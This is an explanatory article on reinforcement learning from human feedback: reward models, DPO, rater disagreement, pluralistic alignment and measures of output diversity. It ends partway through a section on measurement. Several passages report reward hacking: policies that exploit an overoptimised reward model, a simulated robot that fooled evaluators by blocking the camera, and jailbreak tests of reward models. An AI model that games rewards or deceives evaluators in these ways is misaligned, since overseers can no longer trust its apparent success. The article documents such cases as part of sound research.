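# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the case for learning many human-judged behaviours instead of one preference

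## How human judgements become a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People compare two of the system's outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and gives every output a score, and the system then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers first made the method work at scale on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and most leading language models have since been trained with some version of it.

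Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually combines everything people liked about a response into one number. Critics argue that maximising this number discards disagreement between people and makes a model's outputs alike. Some of them propose also asking the judges which outputs differ in ways that matter, then searching for good outputs of every kind. Whether that would help depends on the details of the training process it would change.

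### Goals that resist a formula

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. This suits a video game, which already keeps score. Scrambling an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), has no score. The reward would have to be a formula based on the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. Training the robot to imitate a human demonstration avoids the formula, but works only for tasks a human can demonstrate. That excludes most of what a robot with many joints and a non-human body might do.

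OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt to write a reward by hand. The researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, and spent two hours writing a reward that multiplied a term for backward roll by a weighted sum of terms for height, joint movement and backward slide. The robot flipped, but rather clumsily. A second robot learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour, and flipped more elegantly. The researchers made those choices and judged the elegance themselves, so the example illustrates the point more than it tests it.

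Summarising text offers stronger evidence, because it has a standard formula, ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a summary that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) checked how often the summary in a pair with the higher ROUGE score was also the one human labellers preferred. The two matched about 57% of the time for summaries from ordinary models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the paper's better, feedback-trained model.

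### The recipe

The version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that later work treats as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. The method starts from a pretrained language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and therefore to every whole response. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. This fine-tuned model, called the *reference model*, is the starting point for the later training steps.

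Next, the model writes several responses to one prompt, and a labeller ranks between four and nine of them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair records which response the labeller preferred for that prompt. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the data are noisy, people have different preferences, or both.

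A *reward model* then learns to predict people's choices. It is a copy of a fine-tuned language model with the last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a given prompt and response. The rest of training uses this number, the *single preference score*, in place of human judgements.

The final step, reinforcement learning, uses about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes a response, and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. Labellers never see most of these responses, which makes the method affordable but also makes it depend heavily on the reward model.

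### From choices to scores

The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

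Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, which the formula gives when A's score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, higher than B's. Only the gap matters, so the scores could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting all scores so that the labellers' own written answers had an average score of zero.

Training finds such gaps by penalising bad predictions. For each comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the reward model incurs a loss of

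$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made. In the 80% case, a gap of 1.39 produces an average loss of 0.50. Stretching the gap to 3 raises the average to 0.65, because the one choice in five that favoured B now comes as a great surprise. So the fit settles on the gap that reproduces the observed split.

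The formula also ranks all responses on a single scale. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the two gaps in score add up to 2.77, and the model predicts that 94% will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. It cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### The full objective

A policy that simply chased the score would soon find responses that the reward model overrates. The standard objective therefore adds a charge for moving away from the reference model:

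$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. The right-hand term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. In practice the trainer subtracts $\beta$ times this log-ratio from each response's score. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write a response, that response loses $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began.

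Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The first is to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. To show what happens otherwise, they optimised a series of policies against an early reward model to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation labellers judged them worse even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The second reason is to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. How well the penalty prevents this depends on the objective's exact solution, which can be written as a formula.

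InstructGPT's objective had one more term, weighted by $\gamma$, that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. RLHF had lowered the model's accuracy on some standard language tests, and this term reversed most of the drop.

### The same objective without a reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the reward model can drop out. Their method, DPO, starts from the solution of the objective above, in which the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Read backwards, that says what score a given policy implies:

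$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward quantity is $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy directly:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

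Each DPO training step makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the strongest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

DPO removes a component but keeps the same assumptions about the question people are asked, the single scale for scores, and the penalised objective. If one of these is flawed, DPO has the same flaw. In practice, DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning scores new responses as the policy changes. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning keeps outperforming simpler methods, though he acknowledges that the advantage is hard to quantify.

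### From simulated robots to chatbots

People had trained programs by scoring their actions before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues showed how little feedback a modern system needs. They hid the true reward from the program in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and had people choose the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long. A choice typically took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. The Atari results, from 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat the same kind of learner with access to the real score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the program's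 interactions with its environment.

The same experiments showed failures that have recurred with the method ever since. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. OpenAI reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera instead, and the evaluators approved because it looked like grasping.

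Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explains only part of their advantage.

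InstructGPT extended this from one task to whatever users typed. Labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples, which is the fairer comparison. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. ChatGPT followed, trained with the same methods and small changes to the data collection.

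### What laboratories use now

By 2026 RLHF had become one of several stages in *post-training*, which is all training after a language model has learned to predict text. Lambert divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (which includes RLHF and DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program assigns the reward by checking whether a mathematical result matches the known answer or code passes its tests, so training needs no comparisons or reward model. As in RLHF, the model samples responses and training reinforces the high-scoring ones, but the KL penalty has become optional. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), for instance, describes five training runs on expert-written tasks, none of which used the penalty.

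Tasks such as giving advice or writing an essay have few checkable answers, so developers still use human preference to train models on them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training with verifiable rewards first, then on long software-engineering tasks, and then with RLHF as a separate stage to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. An AI judge now often scores the responses in this kind of stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a language model that reads the conversation and two candidate responses and reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of each before scoring their helpfulness and ranking them. The judge still learns from human preference data. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), judges of this type generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models and are harder for a policy to exploit. Other developers give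 a judge written principles instead of human comparisons, so people influence the scores only through the text of the principles.

Written rubrics break the judgement into parts. Someone, or some model, lists criteria for a good response to a given prompt, and an AI judge marks each one as met or not. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), on essay marking, gives the usual formula:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

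where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. Take three criteria with weights 2, 1 and 1. A response that meets only the heaviest scores 0.5, and so does a response that meets only the other two. The judge knew that they differed; the optimiser never finds out. Rubrics also make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. They combine well with automatic checks, though: *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which verifiable rewards for closed problems plus rubric rewards for open ones beat either alone.

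Many laboratories now train several specialist models and merge them. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own responses and learns from specialist teachers how to improve them. Lambert counts nine teachers for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses RLHF alongside verifiable rewards and trains the final model on the skills of several specialist teachers, including one for alignment. These recipes are much more elaborate than InstructGPT's, but the reinforcement learning in nearly all of them still relies on one number per response.

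### Three choices the recipe leaves open

Nothing in the idea of learning from human judgement requires that number. Three separate decisions lead to it.

Developers decide what to ask people. They came to ask "Which is better?" partly for convenience, because Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. Their labellers could also answer that two clips were equally good, which the fit treated as an even split, or that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the answer. Stiennon and colleagues mention that one might also collect corrections and written explanations. Developers could also ask which of two responses is more like a third, which is a question about what kind of response each one is rather than how good it is.

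Developers also decide which model to fit to the answers. Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score for everybody. If developers recorded who made each comparison, they could use the same data to estimate a score for each group of people or predict how opinion will divide. They could use similarity judgements to build a map on which distance represents difference.

Developers also decide how the optimiser uses the reward model. The standard objective is to raise the average score. With the same reward model, a developer could instead sample many responses and keep the highest-scoring one, as Stiennon and colleagues did in some of their tests, or search for the best response of each kind and keep them all.

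Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually involves asking people which output is better, fitting a single score to their answers, and training the model to maximise that score. If the model's outputs are too similar, any of these three choices might be the cause, and changing the wrong one will not help much.

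## What one preference score leaves out when people disagree

The InstructGPT labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model represents this disagreement only as a smaller gap between the two responses' scores, regardless of the reasons for it. How much information this loses depends on why people disagreed.

### Four reasons for conflicting judgements

Two raters may disagree because they hold different values. If a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, some people want the chatbot to list a few and others want it to say that there are none. Raters may also share values but differ in their circumstances. A physics student and someone who overheard the phrase at a party need different explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A rater may also find two responses equally good and pick one only because an answer is required. Or a rater may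 make a mistake, by misreading a response or missing a false statement in it.

Developers should treat these cases differently. When values clash, they need to decide whose view prevails or build a model that can serve both sides. When circumstances differ, they mostly need more information about the user. When people are indifferent, either response will do, and errors should average out. But every case produces the same data, one vote for A and one for B. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the causes of disagreement in language data, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping each person's answers so that researchers can look for such patterns, but notes that telling real variation from error is still hard in practice.

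Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the causes of disagreement in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses. After leaving out pairs on which every rater was neutral or had only a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these disagreements and assigned one or more causes to each. The most common was a difference in length, which played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous prompts played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%, respectively. Taste or an unclear prompt contributed to more than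 75% of the disagreements.

This is good evidence that not all disagreement is error, but the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes. Even where a difference in length could explain a split between raters, it may not have caused it. Excluding slight preferences also removed many cases where raters were probably indifferent.

### What a 60-40 vote hides

Even if every rater is sincere and careful, a comparison does not record how much that person cares. Suppose raters' satisfaction with two responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, looks like this:

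| | Satisfaction with A | Satisfaction with B |
|---|---|---|
| Six in ten raters | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Four in ten raters | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If six out of ten people vote for response A over response B, a reward model fitted to their votes scores A higher. Training then favours A, even if those six barely notice the improvement and the other four get nothing from it.

Collecting more votes would not solve this problem. Suppose that in a second population, six in ten people love A and get nothing from B (satisfaction of 1.0 against 0), while the other four slightly prefer B (1.0 against 0.9). Average satisfaction is 0.96 for A and 0.40 for B, but the vote is again 60 to 40. Any method that uses only the votes must rank the responses the same way for both populations, so it gets one of them wrong.

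The example assumes that one person's 0.9 is comparable with another's, since the averages would otherwise be meaningless. Economists have long disputed whether such comparisons are valid. The example also assumes that people choose reliably even when two responses are nearly tied, but real raters probably make more mistakes when the choice is close. If everyone in the table chose with the randomness that Bradley-Terry assumes, the six in ten would pick A only 52% of the time, the four in ten would pick B 73% of the time, and B would win by about 58 to 42. Because of these mistakes, the votes partly reflect how strongly people feel. How much they do depends on how often people make mistakes, which can't be worked out from the votes alone.

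### A pooled score is a kind of election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They asked what a Bradley-Terry model learns from pooled comparisons when its score can depend on the response but not on the hidden context.

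They proved that the fitted scores rank the responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a response $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses, it is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of all judgements, across every hidden context, that favour $a$ over $b$. In other words, a response's rank depends on how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

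The result of a Borda election can depend on which other candidates are included. Suppose the first population also judges a response C, which everyone considers a worse version of B. Six in ten people now rank the responses A, B, C, and four in ten rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other responses 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. B now has the top score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. So the response that a reward model favours may depend on which others the developers happened to include.

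Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot for college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. Most users benefit slightly because they have less to read, but poorer students lose information about how to afford college.

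Pooling is less harmful when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, because the fitted scores then rank responses by average satisfaction. Borda count tends to give extreme feelings less weight than an average would, which hurts the poorer students but limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands. However, raters can manipulate Borda count. Someone who wants A to win can vote against A's closest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is the better response.

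The researchers' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. When a rater chooses $a$ over $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people's verdicts on a response are hard to reconcile, the model can fit them better by widening its range.

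The researchers tested whether this detects hidden context using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for a model trained on both without labels distinguishing them.

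They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new method cut this to 13% by judging each response by the bottom percentile of its range of scores, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The rate was 32% when responses were judged by the same model's average scores, so the improvement came from the more cautious scoring.

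Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models are poor at distinguishing responses that divide raters from those they agree on. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's majority labels, scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when they were strongly divided. Their own distributional models were better at telling the two cases apart. A wide range of predicted scores is a useful warning of disagreement, but it does not show which raters prefer which response. It also cannot reliably recover average satisfaction, because the model still learns from votes.

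### One reward model for each group

Recording who cast each vote would at least separate the groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first calculate what a group loses without this. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the pooled reward model and $\phi_u$ those of a model fitted to group $u$ alone. They show that

$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D},$$

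where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the raters, $\epsilon$ measures how far its preferences stand apart from everyone else's, and $D$ limits the size of the numbers that describe a response. The smaller and more unusual the group, the further the pooled score must be from its own. The researchers then derive a minimum shortfall for the group when the policy trains on the pooled score, and call this an impossibility result.

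The theorem's name overstates its result. The theorem compares the shared policy with one made for a single group. If two groups want different things, no shared policy can match the ideal policy for both, whatever the training method. The theorem does show that a compromise serves some groups less well than their own policy would, and that small, unusual groups have reason to worry about this. It does not show that another way of training one policy for everybody would avoid the problem.

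The proposed remedy starts by sorting the raters. The algorithm assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats. It then trains one policy to do as well as possible for the group that it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

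In the table above, this rule would choose B because the worse-off group gets 0.9 under B and nothing under A. But the algorithm would first have to learn those numbers. Because each group votes unanimously, the votes show only that one group prefers A and the other prefers B, not how little the first group would mind getting B. The rule also gives a group of ten people the same power as a group of ten thousand.

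In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long. The new method produced reviews that were both positive and short, though this was an easy compromise because the two preferences do not conflict.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate raters with opposing tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare each trained policy with the original model. The policy trained for the worst-off group won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. The policy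 trained on the ten-to-one mixture won 55% and 45%. Human groups are unlikely to divide as neatly as these simulated ones.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, and a single scale cannot represent a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair when the actual split is two to one.

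Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, a score can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. When they drew random mixtures of opinion about three responses, about 6% produced a cycle. Under their assumptions, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows.

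That is less serious than it sounds. Liu and colleagues assume that people's rankings are partly random and that no response is overwhelmingly better than the others. They also count cycles among three mediocre responses, which hardly matter if everyone has something better to choose. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids the problem of cycles by not using a score. It trains a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one response to another, then looks for a policy whose responses do not lose to any other policy's more than half the time. In the three-way example, that policy gives each response a third of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly points out that always giving the response with the highest Borda count cannot reflect a lack of consensus.

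### How much people's preferences differ

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what people ask for in their own words. They used PRISM, a survey that asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to describe in two to five sentences how an AI model should behave. One researcher labelled the values in every answer, and a second independently labelled a tenth of the answers. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of answers, followed by being friendly and supportive at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

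The low percentages don necessarily show disagreement, since someone who asked for accuracy and did not mention politeness may well want both, as the researchers acknowledge. Disagreement is clearer where people asked for opposite things. Of the about 15% who brought up how human-like an AI should be, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% wanted the opposite. Of the 11% who brought up guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, some calling them censorship. People who asked for truth also meant different things by it, including cited sources, expert consensus, and facts that others would rather not hear. Many answers had conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. A choice between two responses can't express such a condition. The two researchers agreed only moderately on the labels, so the percentages are approximate.

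In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people approve of more than one response. Twenty Malaysians judged AI-written responses to 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. At least two responses won majority approval on 79% of the prompts. Picking one winner per prompt hid this approval. Majorities accepted the responses labelled C on 73 prompts, but those responses won only 14. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

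Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they read. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore mainly reflects how easily people were satisfied. It cannot show that their approval came from different cultural viewpoints, though some of their written reasons suggest it did. A single score can also represent this result by giving the acceptable responses the same number, so the loss that Chua and colleagues describe comes from picking one response as the best.

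### How much of the disagreement is noise

A developer could reply that most disagreement is error and that pooling judgements is the right way to handle it. Raters' judgements in HH-RLHF conflict about 37% of the time, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that much of this variation is thought to be random noise. If so, favouring the majority helps to filter it out.

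The figure by itself is consistent with either rater error or real disagreement. Two raters would conflict in about 37% of cases if everyone agreed about every pair but chose wrongly a quarter of the time, or if nobody made errors but a quarter of people held the opposite view on each pair.

Asking the same person twice helps to tell these apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, about 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 17% of ratings changed by more than 30 points between differently worded prompts with the same meaning.

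The researchers examined 44 of the PRISM cases in which someone had given identical responses very different scores. They judged that 57% involved content on which nobody would have a real preference, such as a greeting. Another 32% involved questions on which people seemed to form an opinion on the spot, such as whether Kanye West is a good role model. This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found, because they studied clear preferences between full responses, while these 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency. Neither study measures what share of preference data in general is noise.

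Even if much of the disagreement is noise, pooling ratings may not remove it. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and excluding the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Adding more raters of the same kind would not cancel that bias. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

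Two raters can want the same outcome and still vote differently because they understood the task differently. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare clips of a simulated vehicle while the rules for scoring its journey stayed fixed. Teaching people a particular way to judge the clips changed their choices, and in some settings so did rewording the question.

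### Scores that depend on the user

A more serious objection is that the score can differ between users. If the reward model also receives a description of the user, $u$, the score becomes $r(x, y, u)$. Information about Pell Grants can then score high for a poorer student and low for a richer one. The Condorcet paradox also disappears, because each person's ranking is consistent. On this view, one score is enough if the reward model has this extra input.

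In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built personal models of this kind. A language model suggested reasons for choosing options and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The researchers then estimated how much each dimension mattered to each participant, in one experiment with 450 people on moral dilemmas and another with 449 on films. Using the named dimensions improved predictions of choices that were not in the model's data. Letting participants correct the model's guesses about them improved the predictions further.

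This answers much of the case against a single score, at least where people differ in taste or circumstances. But it works only if the chatbot has the relevant information when it responds, and people often ask questions without saying anything about themselves. A personal score learned from comparisons is also an unreliable measure of how much someone cares. And some decisions have to apply to everybody. For example, a developer cannot switch off a guardrail for users who dislike it if it exists to protect third parties.

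### Variety among people and variety among outputs

Even a perfect personal score for every user would not guarantee variety. A novelist who asked for ten opening lines might still get ten versions of the same one, because the line that scores highest for that novelist does not change between requests. A model could also write ten very different opening lines that all suit the majority's taste and none that suit readers who wanted something else.

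Nash learning can represent any pattern of majority preferences, including cycles. But Liu and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other in a majority vote and the KL penalty is negligible, the fully trained policy gives only that response. Slocum and colleagues show that optimising against an ordinary reward model can also magnify a majority's lead far beyond its share of the vote, but this happens after the score has been fitted.

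Disagreement does not always call for varied outputs. In the 60-40 example, people are divided about A and B, but giving everyone B produces the highest average satisfaction. Conversely, a model could usefully offer three different responses even when people agree that all three are equally good.

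## What diversity of outputs means and when it is worth having

Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, and it can be measured only after someone chooses which outputs belong to the set and what counts as a difference between two of them. Ten responses to the same question may share hardly a phrase but all recommend the same car, or they may open with the same sentence and recommend ten different cars.

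### Which outputs to compare

Most studies of output diversity give a model the same prompt many times and compare the responses. This measures diversity *within a prompt*, which a novelist relies on when asking repeatedly for an opening line. The responses can differ because the model samples them at random, and a setting called the *temperature* makes unlikely choices more or less common.

Diversity *across prompts* compares the responses to different requests. A model has little of it if its stories about a shipwreck, a divorce and a dragon all end with the hero learning to forgive. Researchers can also compare several models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from ecology to measure the variety within each model, the distance between the models' average responses, and the variety of all the models'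 responses pooled together. Fifteen models could each repeat themselves and still differ from one another, or each give varied responses that cover the same range as the others'.

Other notions concern viewpoints. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralism:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question, often within a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
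- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully takes up a viewpoint or style that someone specifies. How reliably it does this is its *steerability*.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If 60% of that population would say yes, a model that says yes half the time is more varied but less faithful.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A model that gives the same balanced survey of opinion every time has Overton pluralism but no diversity within a prompt. Another might answer a question the same way every time by default, yet write as a Catholic, a Marxist or a pirate on request. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a claim of pluralism should specify whose judgements define success, which could be those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

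### Differences of wording, meaning and use

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) prints some of GPT-4o's responses to repeated prompts. Asked five times for the best car to get in 2023, it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time, in slightly different words. Asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, it wrote nearly the same sentence each time and gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. The die responses differ in little more than the number, but that difference matters because the number is all the user wanted.

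A difference in meaning may not matter to the user either. Two stories with the same plot and different character names differ slightly in meaning, but someone who has read one gains little from the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore call two responses *functionally equivalent* unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other.

Variety of wording can rise while variety of meaning falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report that post-training raised the variety score for word sequences in one model's stories from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that the stories had become more diverse.

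### Measuring the variety of five jokes

The simplest measure of diversity counts word sequences. The standard version, given in *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), divides the number of distinct sequences of a given length by the total number. "To be or not to be" contains five two-word sequences, four of them distinct, so it scores 0.8. Longer texts repeat more sequences, so length alone lowers the score. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this by comparing the number of distinct sequences with the number expected from random draws. Both versions compare only wording, so they can't detect paraphrases.

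The other main measures of diversity start from how similar two responses are. Suppose a model writes five jokes. Three are versions of one knock-knock joke, and the other two are different from it and from each other. We can score the similarity of two jokes as 1 if they are versions of the same joke and 0 otherwise.

Counting the classes gives 3.

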